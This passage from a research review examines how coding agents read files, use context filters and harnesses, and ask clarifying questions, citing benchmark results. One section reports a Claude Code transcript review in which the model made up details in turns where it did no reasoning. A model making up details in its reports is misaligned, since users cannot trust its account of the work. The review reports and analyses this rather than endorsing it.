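With the location, the agent did about as well as with the whole search and read 30.4% fewer tokens. But with only 100 tasks, the experiment could easily have missed a true difference of several points.

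The search was still needed to find the location. That location wasn't taken from the human fix, so it may have been wrong for some tasks, and the result doesn't show how well the agent would do if it always started in the right place.

This experiment is close to the test that could distinguish a skilled agent from one with a fixed habit. In that test, the prompt already contains what the agent would look up. But Xiao, Liu and colleagues report only token totals, which don't show how many files the agent opened after it received the location. ContextBench's sufficiency test doesn't distinguish the two either, because the model had nothing to read beyond the gold context.

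An informative version would supply the gold context, leave the repository available, and count what the agent reads before its first edit. If the agent kept reading without raising its success rate, that would be strong evidence that it reads more than it needs. Running the same test on the model before and after reinforcement learning would show whether training had increased the unnecessary reading.

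### Filtering reads before the agent sees them

*SWE-Pruner* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) includes a preliminary analysis of Claude Sonnet 4.5 running in mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified. Reading, which includes searching and listing directories as well as opening files, accounted for 76.1% of all tokens, running programs for 12.1%, and editing for 11.8%. The large share for reading may not be excessive, since a bug fix can require a lot of reading and very little writing.

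Wang and colleagues filtered the text from files and searches before the agent saw it, to find out how much of it the agent could do without. When the agent opens a file or searches, it can add a question such as "How is authentication handled?" A small model then scores each line for relevance to the question, and the agent receives only the lines that score high enough. The researchers tested the filter on all 500 tasks.

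| Model | Solved, unfiltered → filtered | Average rounds | Change in tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.6% → 72.0% | 51.0 → 41.7 | −23.1% |
| GLM-4.6 | 55.4% → 56.6% | 49.3 → 36.6 | −38.3% |

This is better evidence that the agent reads more than it needs than the evidence from deleting old text, because here the agent never saw the filtered lines. It also needed fewer rounds, so it wasn't making up for the missing lines with extra reads. The improvements in success are too small to rule out chance, but there is no sign of harm. However, the agent also had to state what it was looking for, which might have focused its reading even without the filter.

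The result didn't carry over to a different model. Xiao, Liu and colleagues tested the same filter with GPT-5.6-Luna on 400 of the tasks.

| Method | Solved | Average steps | Change in input tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full history | 78.00% | 14.7 | None |
| SWE-Pruner | 73.00% | 18.5 | −15.3% |
| AgentDiet | 77.75% | 16.0 | −32.3% |
| TraceLite | 78.25% | 17.5 | −33.1% |
| LongCodeZip | 64.50% | 12.9 | −55.1% |

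Here, GPT-5.6-Luna solved 20 fewer tasks with the filter and took almost four more steps per task. Xiao, Liu and colleagues set every compression method to the same target ratio, which may have made the filter remove too much, since it normally sets its own ratio. GPT-5.6-Luna also took only 14.7 steps per task without the filter, compared with 51.0 rounds for Claude. When an agent reads little, the filter has fewer unneeded lines to remove before it starts removing ones the agent needs.

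When LongCodeZip, which selects blocks of code by a statistical estimate of their relevance, removed more than half of the input tokens, the agent took fewer steps and solved far fewer tasks. An agent therefore doesn't always compensate for missing text, and a drop in steps after a deletion is a good sign only if the success rate holds.

### Removing a reason to reread

*CORVUS* describes a harness that changes how agents see files they have already opened. In an ordinary harness, a file's text stays at the point in the history where the agent read it, even if the agent later edits the file. With CORVUS, the agent registers a file once, and the harness adds the file's current version to the end of the prompt before every turn, so reopening the file provides nothing new.

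Repeated reads fell by 22% to 86% in tests with four models on 573 tasks from SWE-PolyBench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. The comparison agent had the same tools except for the file-reading tool. Its repeat rate with Claude Sonnet 4 on SWE-PolyBench Verified was the 26% mentioned earlier.

| Model | Solved, ordinary → CORVUS (both benchmarks) | Average turns (SWE-PolyBench Verified) |
| --- | --- | --- |
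| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19.2% → 20.1% | 13.9 → 11.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.8% → 24.6% | 36.9 → 26.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.1% → 29.5% | 45.0 → 28.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 20.1% → 21.1% | 22.6 → 19.2 |

Success barely changed, so the agents didn't need many of those repeated reads once the harness kept their files up to date. Some of the rereading was useful under the ordinary harness, though, and the count includes rereads after an edit as well as strict duplicates.

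Fewer read calls also don't mean that the agent saw less of each file, because CORVUS automatically supplies every registered file in every turn. Input tokens still fell by 9% to 50%, partly because the attempts were shorter and partly because old copies of files no longer accumulated in the history.

### Whether the supply of information drives gathering

How much an agent reads could depend on how much its tools return. If they return less, an agent that takes whatever is available should read less, but one trying to reach a certain level of understanding could read more.

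The same filter cut GLM-4.6's rounds by 26% on bug fixes but raised them by 29% to 41% on SWE-QA, a benchmark of questions about code. Wang and colleagues found that on SWE-QA the model tended to open more files before answering, and its scores stayed the same or fell slightly. Claude's number of rounds on those questions changed by less than 3%. The effect of supplying less context therefore depends on both the model and the task.

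Making the text harder to read had a clearer effect. On 50 tasks, Xiao, Liu and colleagues replaced all tool output with images of the text. The agent solved 45 tasks in an average of 12.6 steps with ordinary text, and 37 in 17.9 steps with images. When they also reduced the resolution, it solved 29 in 20.3 steps. The extra steps are consistent with the agent trying to recover information it had missed.

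*ENVOPT* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) kept the information the same and changed how it was organized. A research agent rearranges the files and tools that another agent works with, and keeps a change if it lowers cost without appearing to reduce accuracy. In one case, the research agent built a catalogue that links database tables to their source files, and in another it wrote a program that ranks the files most likely to matter for a bug.

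On AutomationBench, a set of office tasks using services such as Slack and Gmail, the reorganization cut Claude Haiku 4.5's costs by 72.7% and raised its success rate from 2.3% to 16.7%. The same environment cut costs by 68.1% for the stronger Claude Opus 5, whose success rate rose from 33.8% to 35.2%.

Opus 5 could therefore do these tasks equally well for about a third of the cost. Some of the work it saved may still have been necessary originally, since finding the same facts in a badly organized environment may have required more searching. How much an agent needs to gather depends on its surroundings as well as the task. The cost also includes reasoning and writing, so we can't tell how much of the saving came from reading less. Because the research agent kept only changes that reduced cost, its successes don't show how agents generally respond to changes in the context they are given.

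Faults in the harness can also create a need for information. Zeng and colleagues found that three harnesses started SWE-bench tasks in the wrong Python environment. In many trajectories, imports failed and agents retried them. The agents had good reason to investigate these errors, which a working setup would have prevented.

A better reading tool can reduce or increase an agent's work. In *CODESTRUCT* (Kim, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), the agent asks for a function or class by name instead of a range of lines. If it opens a large file without naming anything, it first gets a list of the file's contents. In the paper's example, an agent reads about 50 lines to find a function with the new tool, compared with about 300 with ordinary tools. For most of the six models tested on SWE-bench Verified, total tokens fell by 12% to 38%.

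GPT-5-nano, a small model, used more computation with the new tools. Its success rate also rose by 20.8 percentage points, and the share of attempts that ended without a fix fell from 46.6% to 7.2%. Kim and colleagues attribute the extra computation to attempts that kept exploring instead of failing early, which suggests that the agent had previously been doing too little.

The new tools change editing as well as reading. Agents can replace or delete a function by name, and the tool rejects edits that would introduce a syntax error. Some of the savings may come from fewer failed edits, so the overall comparison doesn't show how much the agents gained from reading less.

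## Whether runs that gather more succeed more often

Recorded runs in which nobody intervened are much more plentiful than experiments that delete or supply context. Sorting these runs by how much the agent read and comparing success rates can be badly misleading, because hard tasks cause both long searches and failures.

### How hard tasks distort the comparison

Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at easy tasks and 100 at hard ones. It reads many files in 20 of the easy attempts and 80 of the hard ones.

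| Tasks | Success after reading few files | Success after reading many |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 68 of 80 (85%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Hard | 6 of 20 (30%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| All | 74 of 100 (74%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |

Within each of the two kinds of task, runs that read many files succeed more often, but when the tasks are combined, reading many files seems to lower the success rate by 24 percentage points. Bai and colleagues found the same overall pattern in real runs, where tasks that used more input tokens had lower success rates. They point out that differences in task difficulty could explain this.

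Adjusting for how difficult people find each task would remove only part of the problem. SWE-bench Verified includes developers' estimates of how long each fix would take, but these had a rank correlation of only 0.32 with the tokens that agents used. Of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% took more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. Comparing attempts by the same agent at the same task is safer.

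### Cheap and costly attempts at the same task

Bai and colleagues ran eight models in the OpenHands harness, four times each on all 500 tasks, for a total of 16,000 attempts. They ranked each model's four attempts at a task from cheapest to most expensive. Each rank includes every task, so task difficulty is the same across ranks.

Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest attempts to the second cheapest and then levelled off. In a separate analysis that ranked attempts by output tokens, accuracy declined at the higher ranks. Repeated edits and repeated file views both rose sharply with cost. Bai and colleagues suggest that many expensive failures involve redundant reading and editing.

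Ranking attempts within each task removes differences in difficulty, but how well an attempt goes can still affect how long it lasts. Suppose an agent's first fix works in 60% of its attempts at a task, and it stops after 40 turns. In the other 40%, its own test shows that the fix failed, so it continues to turn 80 and repairs half of them. The short attempts then have a 100% success rate, compared with 50% for the long ones, even if the agent read the same files before its first edit in every attempt.

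The bias can also go the other way. An agent that gives up early fails at low cost, which could explain why the cheapest attempts did slightly worse. The small rise in accuracy and the levelling off therefore do not show what effect an additional read has. The result is more useful for prediction, because a user who sees an attempt becoming expensive has little reason to expect a better fix.

Repeated views go with higher cost partly because every view adds to the history that the harness resends. Some of the repeated views probably came after edits. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, searching and inspecting the code took up about 30% of rounds, while fixing, testing and finishing up took about 60%, so much of the extra cost may come from work after the first edit.

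### Comparing attempts before the outcome is settled

A better comparison would count only the reads, searches and diagnostics before the first edit, when the agent hasn't yet seen a fix fail. Let $x_{ij}$ be that count for attempt $j$ at task $i$, and let $y_{ij}$ be 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. The relationship within tasks is then

$$b = \frac{\sum_{i,j}(x_{ij}-\bar{x}_i)(y_{ij}-\bar{y}_i)}{\sum_{i,j}(x_{ij}-\bar{x}_i)^2}$$

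where $\bar{x}_i$ and $\bar{y}_i$ are the averages for task $i$. If $b$ is 0.01, each additional action goes with a success rate one percentage point higher. Tasks on which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails add nothing to the numerator, so only tasks with mixed results determine whether $b$ is positive or negative.

A positive $b$ would suggest that outcome rewards would reinforce reading before the first edit, as with the test suggested earlier for Du and colleagues' trajectories. Bai and colleagues published their trajectories, so other researchers could calculate $b$ for each of the eight models.

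Even this comparison wouldn't prove that reading caused success. An agent whose first search goes wrong may read more files and also be more likely to edit the wrong one. Researchers could avoid this by starting many attempts from the same point in a trajectory and making a random half of them open one more file.

### Differences between models

On average, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5. The ranking of models by token use stayed much the same on the 230 tasks that all eight models solved and on the 100 that none solved, so the ranking doesn't depend on which tasks each model solved.

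On the 230 solved tasks, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 viewed and edited files less often than the costlier Qwen3-Coder-480B, Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi-K2. About half of the file actions by those three models were repeats on the same file. The tasks evidently didn't require so many actions, since other models solved them with fewer. But a model that picks up less from a file the first time may need to view it again. Some models may also have memorized more of these repositories in training.

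Models that used more tokens generally solved more tasks, but there were only eight models, so a few exceptions matter a lot. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 had high accuracy at low cost, while Kimi-K2 had the highest cost and the lowest accuracy.

The models differed more in token use when they failed. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used less than 0.5 million more tokens on the tasks that no model solved than on the tasks that every model solved, while Kimi-K2 used about 2 million more. Bai and colleagues suggest that models keep exploring and rereading because they have no reliable way to recognise that they can't solve a task.

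These differences are good evidence that models have consistent habits across tasks, but they don't show that reinforcement learning caused them. The models also differ in size, pretraining text, example trajectories and how well they can use the harness's tools. The three versions of Claude Sonnet in the study are more alike, but could still differ in any of these ways. Isolating the effect of reinforcement learning requires comparing the same model before and after that stage, as is possible with the training records of software agents.

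The study also compares models on a job that is almost entirely information gathering. Each agent could inspect the repository and run tests, but instead of fixing the bug, it had to estimate how many tokens the fix would take. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 spent more than twice as much on the estimate as on the fix. Claude Sonnet 4.5 spent about a third as much on the estimate as on the fix, and its estimates correlated best with actual output tokens, though the correlation was only 0.39. More investigation therefore didn't reliably go with better estimates, but the models again differed in more than how much they investigated.

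### The same number of lookups with different results

Two agents can make the same number of calls and get very different results. *MEMTRACK* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 47 scenarios set in simulated software companies. In each scenario, the agent answers roughly three questions in turn by searching chat messages, work tickets and code. These are the results without added memory tools.

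| Model | Tool calls | Redundant calls | Correctness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 13.2 | 20.6% | 60.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.7 | 23.7% | 14.4% |

A language model judge marked a call as redundant if it repeated an earlier call or a broader earlier call had already covered it. The two models had similar shares of redundant calls, so redundancy can't explain much of the gap in correctness. GPT-5 may have chosen better calls or made better use of the results.

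The repeats often came long after the original lookup. In one run, a GPT-5 agent opened the same ticket on its 8th and 25th calls. As with repeated file reads, some of these lookups may have helped, so the redundancy score doesn't show that a fifth of the calls were useless. Giving the agents tools for storing and searching memories didn't reduce the redundant share, which stayed between 21% and 24%. Deshpande and colleagues observed that the models generally looked things up again instead of using the memory tools.

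### Reading before the task is known

In *Studying Without a Syllabus*, Samuel, Ursekar and colleagues (2026) had a studying system explore a set of files and tools without knowing what tasks would follow. The system left notes, indexes or scripts for a second agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, which then attempted the tasks. The researchers compared four studying methods, running each three times, and plotted the number of files read during study against the second agent's score.

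| Benchmark | Files | Relation between files read and score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BCP-G | About 100,000 web documents | Positive |
| OfficeQA | 697 US Treasury bulletins | Negative |
| Harvey LAB | 9,288 documents of a fictional law firm | Nearly flat |
| Apex Agents | 4 to 170 in each of the workplaces examined | Nearly flat |

The positive and negative relations depend largely on one method, Corpus2Skill, which processes every document and arranges the collection into a directory by topic. On BCP-G, where the second agent otherwise has to search the documents with shell commands, Corpus2Skill raised the agent's score from 0.197 to 0.471. On OfficeQA, the agent scored 0.535 with Corpus2Skill and 0.549 without any prior study. Samuel and colleagues caution that the amount of reading varied with the method, so the gain on BCP-G may have come from the directory rather than the number of files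 read.

They also varied the study budget from \$1 to \$50, which is better evidence because they set the amount themselves. On OfficeQA and Apex Agents, larger budgets brought no sustained improvement. On Harvey LAB, the two methods that let an agent decide how to study improved from 0.271 to 0.348 and from 0.249 to 0.332. A larger budget can pay for more reading, writing and testing, so these gains may not come from reading more files.

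Studying can also do harm. In one Apex Agents task, incomplete notes led the second agent to general pricing documents instead of the two files with the figures it needed.

These results concern preparation before a task, which differs from reading during one. An agent that is preparing doesn't know the question yet, so it can't tell which files would change the answer.

### Reads per edit in Claude Code

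Product records show how agents behave in ordinary work, but nobody controls which tasks the agents receive. The best-known analysis comes from Stella Laurenzo, director of AMD's AI group, who complained on GitHub in April 2026 that Claude Code had been unusable for complex engineering since its February updates. According to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* (2026), she analysed 234,760 tool calls from 6,852 sessions. Claw Times, citing The Register, reports that the average number of code reads before an edit fell from 6.6 to 2.

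The figures come from a dissatisfied customer's logs, which a language model helped to analyse. According to a line from the report, quoted by a commenter in the Hacker News discussion *Issue: Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates*, Claude Opus 4.6 produced the report from its own session logs. The counts may still be right, but someone should recount them with a fixed program.

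The ratio of reads to edits can also fall when an agent reads just as much as before. An agent that makes 66 reads and 10 edits has a ratio of 6.6. If it splits the same changes into 33 smaller edits, the ratio falls to 2. The complaint also described Claude rewriting whole files more often, which would tend to raise the ratio by replacing several edits with one.

A change in the type of work could also have lowered the ratio. Anthropic found in a study of Claude Code sessions that the share spent on debugging fell by nearly half over seven months. Suppose debugging takes 10 reads per edit and writing new code takes 1.5. If 60% of edits are for debugging, the average is 6.6. Halving that share lowers the average only to about 4, and the share would have to fall to about 6% for the average to reach 2. Laurenzo described her team's work as very consistent, so a change that large seems unlikely.

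If the agent did read less, the complaint is consistent with it skipping useful reads. But Wallstreetcn's *Claude Code "Flops" After Update, Thinking Depth Plummets 67%* (2026) reports that the same analysis also found that the agent reasoned much less. Less reasoning could have caused both the fall in reading and the worse code. If so, making the agent open more files might not have restored its performance.

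Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published later in April, attributes the wider complaints to three product changes. It doesn't discuss reads per edit, so the last column below is an inference.

| Change | In effect in 2026 | Possible effect on reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Fewer reads |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour | March 26 to April 10 | More repeated reads |
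| Instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls | April 16 to 20 | Unclear |

These changes can't fully explain Laurenzo's figures. She dated the decline to February, before any of them, and the last one came after her complaint. The lower default effort could explain part of the fall in March. But when Boris Cherny, Anthropic's head of Claude Code, examined five transcripts from another user, he found that every request had used high effort. He wrote on Hacker News (as bcherny) that the model had done no reasoning in the turns where it made up details, and pointed to a feature that lets the model adjust how much it reasons in each turn.

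Anthropic reported that its API, which gives developers direct access to the models, was unaffected. Willison (2026) concluded that the faults were in the harness, not the models. A harness can therefore make an agent forgetful and repetitive without retraining, so a trend in reads per edit is weak evidence about reinforcement learning.

Larger datasets don't solve this problem, because comparing long and short sessions would still mix the effect of gathering with differences in tasks and users. *87% Agent, 13% Human* (Vaughan, 2026) summarises a study of GitHub Copilot that covers 13.5 million sessions and 774.7 million tool calls from one week in June 2026, or about 57 calls per session. Even in a dataset of this size, the user's expertise could affect both gathering and success. Anthropic's study found that sessions succeed more often when the user knows the subject well, and an expert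 may also name the right file, which saves the agent a search. A provider could avoid this problem by randomly assigning sessions to versions of the harness that encourage more or less reading before the first edit, then comparing how often users keep the resulting code.

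## When agents ask clarifying questions

If a user leaves out something an agent needs, the agent can ask for it. Unlike reading a file, asking a question takes up the user's time, and the user may reply an hour later or not know the answer. But the user may know things that no file contains, such as which of two possible behaviours they want.

### What a question is worth

Suppose a user asks for a customer list sorted by name and doesn't say whether they mean first names or surnames. The agent gives surnames a probability of 0.8 and can implement either version correctly 90% of the time. If it guesses surnames, it succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Asking first raises that probability to 0.90, a gain of 0.18.

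Now suppose the agent first opens another page of the program, sees that it sorts by surname, and raises its probability to 0.98. The question is then worth only 0.018, probably too little to justify interrupting the user. An agent that asks before it reads can therefore waste the user's time.

Agents could avoid many questions by reading the project. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) examined 100 coding sessions with real users. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out requirements that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later, the agent could have inferred 52% from the project itself, and the rest presumably had to come from the user.

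Sometimes asking doesn't help because the user doesn't know the answer either. In the paper's main example, a user wants the program to retry payments that time out. Most of these payments had already gone through, so a simple retry would charge those customers twice. The user doesn't know this, but the agent can find it in the request logs.

### Training with nobody to answer

In outcome training on tasks like those in SWE-bench, the agent has a repository and a verifier but no user, so asking a question can't raise its success rate and may lower it. If the harness returns a message that nobody is available, the question uses up a turn. If the harness treats any message without a tool call as the end of the attempt, the agent is stopped before it has fixed anything.

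Suppose the agent asks a question in 10% of its attempts and all of those attempts fail, while half of the others succeed. By the earlier formula, the average push per attempt is about −0.09, so training makes questions rarer. Adding a user after questions have almost disappeared would have little effect at first, as with rare reads.

Vague practice tasks can also teach an agent to guess. If the hidden tests in the sorting example accept only sorting by surname, training rewards the attempts that happened to choose surnames. The agent learns to sort by surname instead of asking, and the next user may want first names. Developers often remove tasks that a model always fails, which also removes tasks it could solve only by asking.

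### Which missing information matters

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, measured which kinds of missing information most reduce a coding agent's performance. They took 112 SWE-bench issues that expert annotators had marked as seriously underspecified, and sorted the missing information into six kinds. They then had GPT-5 rewrite each of the 500 SWE-bench Verified issues three times, leaving out different kinds of information each time.

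An agent that was not allowed to ask questions attempted 700 of these rewritten issues and solved 23.7%, compared with 43.8% when it had the original text. The agent used the OpenHands harness and Seed OSS 36B, a freely available model.

To divide this loss among the kinds of information, the researchers used Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a result among the factors that produced it. The value of kind $i$ is

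$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \big[v(B_i \cup \{i\}) - v(B_i)\big]$$

where $n$ is the number of kinds, $B_i$ is the set of kinds that come before $i$ in a given order, and $v$ is the predicted success rate with a given set. Suppose predicted success is 10% with neither of two kinds, 25% with error messages alone, 15% with the expected behaviour alone, and 40% with both. Error messages add 15 points if they come first and 25 if they come second, so their value is 20 points. The expected behaviour adds 5 or 15, so its value is 10.

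The predictions came from three statistical models that estimated success based on the kinds of information in an issue. The weights below are the resulting values, scaled to add up to 1.

| Kind of information | Missing from the 112 issues | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What goes wrong, such as an error message | 65% | 0.340 |
| How to implement the change | 37% | 0.184 |
| Software version and environment | 3% | 0.163 |
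| Steps to reproduce the problem | 12% | 0.143 |
| Expected behaviour | 33% | 0.105 |
| External references | 15% | 0.065 |

Error information plausibly matters most because a stack trace often names the file and line where the program failed, so the agent has less to search. The rest of the ranking is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap, and the researchers call the order indicative. They also averaged absolute values, which show how much each kind of information changes the prediction but not whether it raises or lowers it.

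The prediction models may not be very informative either. The researchers report accuracy above 80%, compared with 52% for always predicting the more common result. But if the agent solved only 23.7% of the issues, always predicting failure would be right about 76% of the time.

The paper also concludes that the information missing most often isn't the most valuable, but its table and text disagree on the figures behind this conclusion. The table gives 65% for error information and 33% for expected behaviour, as above, while the discussion swaps them. If the table is right, error information is both the most valuable kind and the one most often missing.

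### Rewarding questions that users can answer

A question about valuable information is still useless if the user can't answer it. Vijayvargiya and colleagues had GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano write questions about the 500 issues, and counted a question as answerable if the original issue contained the answer and the rewritten one didn't. Answerable questions tended to be about something the user could see, copy or run, such as a stack trace or the Python version. Questions about the program's internal workings, such as the order in which its components run, were often unanswerable.

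The researchers then trained CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter model that writes questions before a separate coding agent starts work. They first fine-tuned it on 3,000 examples, then used group-relative training with the reward

$$R = \tfrac{1}{4}\,(r_{\text{new}} + r_{\text{varied}} + r_{\text{answerable}} + r_{\text{relevant}})$$

Here $r_{\text{new}}$ is the share of questions that the issue doesn't already answer, and $r_{\text{varied}}$ is the share that aren't similar to other questions in the set or to recent questions about other issues. $r_{\text{answerable}}$ is the share that the original issue answers, and $r_{\text{relevant}}$ is the average weight from the table above. A set that scores below 0.5 on either of the first two measures gets no credit for the later ones. The reward doesn't include whether the agent solved the task, because checking that would require a full coding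 attempt for every set of questions.

They tested the questions on 250 rewritten issues, with a simulated user that took its answers from the original text.

| Source of questions | Questions per issue | Answerable | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | Not applicable | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 33.9% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 36.9% | 35.6% |
| CLARITI after fine-tuning only | 1.5 | 38.2% | 24.2% |
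| CLARITI without the answerability reward | 2.5 | 34.1% | 24.4% |
| CLARITI without the relevance reward | 2.2 | 39.0% | 32.0% |
| CLARITI with the full reward | 3.0 | 37.3% | 36.8% |
| None, but with the original issue | 0 | Not applicable | 41.6% |

CLARITI did about as well as GPT-5 with 41% fewer questions; their scores differed by 1.2 points, or three issues. CLARITI seems to have needed fewer questions mainly because it chose better things to ask about. About 26% of its questions asked for error information, compared with 10% of GPT-5's, so it asked about errors more often per issue (0.8 times compared with 0.5) despite asking fewer questions overall.

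Most of the agent's questions were still unanswerable. When the researchers removed the answerability reward, success fell to 24.4%, and they argue from this that unanswerable questions harm the agent by filling its context with useless text. But GPT-5 nano asked twice as many questions, with almost the same share of answerable ones, and reached 29.6%, so unanswerable questions can't fully explain the drop.

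Reinforcement learning doubled the number of questions, from 1.5 to 3.0 per issue, even though every part of the reward is a share or an average. The filters may be one reason for the increase. Suppose each question has a 20% chance of being redundant, meaning that it asks for something the issue already states. A single question then fails the first filter 20% of the time. A set of three fails only if at least two are redundant, which happens about 10% of the time.

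### How the value of an answer changes with time

CLARITI asks all its questions before the coding agent starts. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, tested what happens when information arrives later. In 84 tasks with incomplete instructions, they inserted the missing information as a user message 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through, based on the average length of the same model's runs with complete instructions. The agent could not ask questions, so the experiment measures the value of the answer separately from the agent's skill at asking.

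The researchers expected the value to fall as the agent commits itself to a wrong assumption. They write this as

$$V(t) \le V(0)\,\big(1 - C(t)\big)$$

where $V(t)$ is the value of an answer at time $t$ and $C(t)$ is the share of actions so far that depended on the missing information. The bound treats those actions as impossible to undo.

Each figure below is the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. MCP-Atlas tests agents on short tasks with many tools, and SWE-Bench Pro tests them on code. "Goal" means the instructions left the desired result unclear, and "input" means they didn't say which data to use.

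| Tasks and missing information | Complete instructions | 10% | 50% | 90% | Never supplied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

On MCP-Atlas, agents that learned the goal early did almost as well as agents that knew it from the start, but learning it late did not help. Information about missing inputs stayed useful for longer, perhaps because an agent can find the right data by exploring.

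On the coding tasks, even an answer at 90% raised success from 0.46 to 0.71 for goals and from 0.63 to 0.75 for inputs, which contradicts the abstract's claim that any answer after the midpoint is worse than none. Agents can revise code after a late answer, so the commitment in the formula may be small. The coding results are noisy, though. They come from only 18 tasks, and some of these took a single action with complete instructions, so all five "times" were the same for those tasks. An answer at 10% also did better than complete instructions, perhaps by chance or because agents pay more attention to a separate message.

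In another 300 sessions on simulated office tasks, Gulati and colleagues gave three models a tool for asking clarifying questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude halfway through. On MCP-Atlas, that would be late to ask about a missing goal.

These rates don't show how often the models ask on their own, because the prompt warned them that critical information might be missing and told them to ask for it. Gemini's rate of zero is striking given that instruction. Every task had something missing, so GPT-5.2's asking in half the sessions isn't evidence of needless questions, although the researchers call it an over-clarifier.

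Claude succeeded in 11% of sessions and GPT-5.2 in 3%. The simulated user supplied the missing information whatever the model asked, so better questions are unlikely to explain the difference, although the researchers suggest they might.

### Needless questions and missed ones

A count of questions doesn't show whether the agent asked the right ones. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), from Scale AI, uses tasks with gaps or contradictions that the agent discovers only as it works. Its Ask-F1 score combines precision, the share of questions that address one of these obstacles, with recall, the share of obstacles addressed. If a task has four obstacles, an agent that addresses all four with ten questions has a precision of 0.4 and a recall of 1, for a score of 0.57. An agent that asks only two questions, each addressing a different obstacle, scores 0.67, and one that never asks scores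 zero.

*CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a similar score to compare three systems running the same model, Qwen3.8-27B. The test had 419 programming tasks with missing requirements and 80 with complete requirements, and each system could ask up to five questions per task.

| System | Precision | Recall | Complete tasks on which it asked anyway |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 20.9% | 6.3% | 5.0% |
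| OpenHands | 14.3% | 8.4% | 32.5% |
| CONTRA | 19.1% | 20.7% | 5.0% |

Claude Code and OpenHands both failed to ask more than 90% of the questions on the reference list. OpenHands also asked questions on about a third of the tasks that needed none, compared with one in twenty for Claude Code. Both used the same model, so the harness must account for much of that difference.

CONTRA is a method for choosing questions that needs no training. For each candidate question, it generates two plausible answers, writes three programs for each answer, and runs all six on the same inputs. It keeps the question only if the two groups of programs reliably give different results. This is close to a test of the value of information, since an answer that wouldn't change the program isn't worth asking for. But CONTRA doesn't account for how likely each answer is, so it can keep a question whose answer the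 agent would almost certainly have guessed.

Prompting GPT-5.5 to ask when necessary gave a recall of 15.1%, and CONTRA raised it to 36.7%. The share of programs that passed the tests rose only from 62.5% to 64.6%. The code may have improved so little because many of the missed questions were probably ones where the model's default choice was already right, or where the tests didn't depend on the answer.

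An agent can also report its assumptions after it finishes the work, so the user can correct them without an interruption. Fang and colleagues built a Claude Code plugin that does this. On 40 small tasks, the plugin listed 262 decisions, including 116 that a separate review had found but that were missing from Claude Code's own account. If late corrections are as useful in coding as the SWE-Bench Pro results suggest, these reports could replace some clarifying questions.

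In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) measured how quickly agents get the information they need. They created 2,250 vague programming tasks and tested eleven agents on them, all with an instruction that encouraged asking questions. Their main measure of efficiency is the average turn in which the agent obtained each missing requirement. For example, if an agent obtained two requirements in the first turn and one in the third, the average is 1.67.

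GPT5-Coder recovered 95% of the missing requirements in an average of 1.49 turns, while Qwen2.5-Coder recovered 64% in 2.40. GPT5-Coder tended to put several questions into one message, so it didn't necessarily ask fewer questions. The average also leaves out requirements the agent never recovered, so Aider, a coding tool running GPT-5, looks almost as efficient as GPT5-Coder at 1.58 turns, even though it recovered only 40%. A second score in the paper corrects for this by giving no credit for missed requirements and less credit for late ones.

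### How closely simulated users resemble real ones

These studies probably overstate how much asking helps. Their simulated users reply at once, never lose patience and can see the right answer. In most cases researchers created the gap by deleting text that a person had originally written, but a real user may have left the same detail out because they didn't know it, as in the payment example.

The bias can also go the other way. Vijayvargiya and colleagues treat a question as unanswerable if the original issue doesn't contain the answer, but a real user could often run a command and paste the output. They acknowledge that real users may know more or less than the issue text.

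Li, Wu and Chang compared their vague requests with real ones. Two experts rated the naturalness of 50 of the vague requests and of questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask for help. The vague requests averaged 4.12 out of 5 and the Stack Overflow questions averaged 4.25. The difference wasn't statistically significant, although a sample this small could miss a real difference. The comparison covered only the initial requests, not the replies, which came from a fixed script.

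To check whether their simulated user behaves consistently, Liu, Liu and colleagues regenerated 30 of its messages five times each. Of the 150 versions, 96% contained exactly the information the user was supposed to have. This consistency makes the benchmark more repeatable, but it does not show that the simulated user is realistic. None of these studies compared simulated and real users' answers to the same questions.

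### What training does to asking

The studies described here don't establish whether training with outcome rewards makes agents ask fewer questions, leaves their questions rare, or makes them ask more, because none of the studies trains the same model this way both with and without a user who answers.

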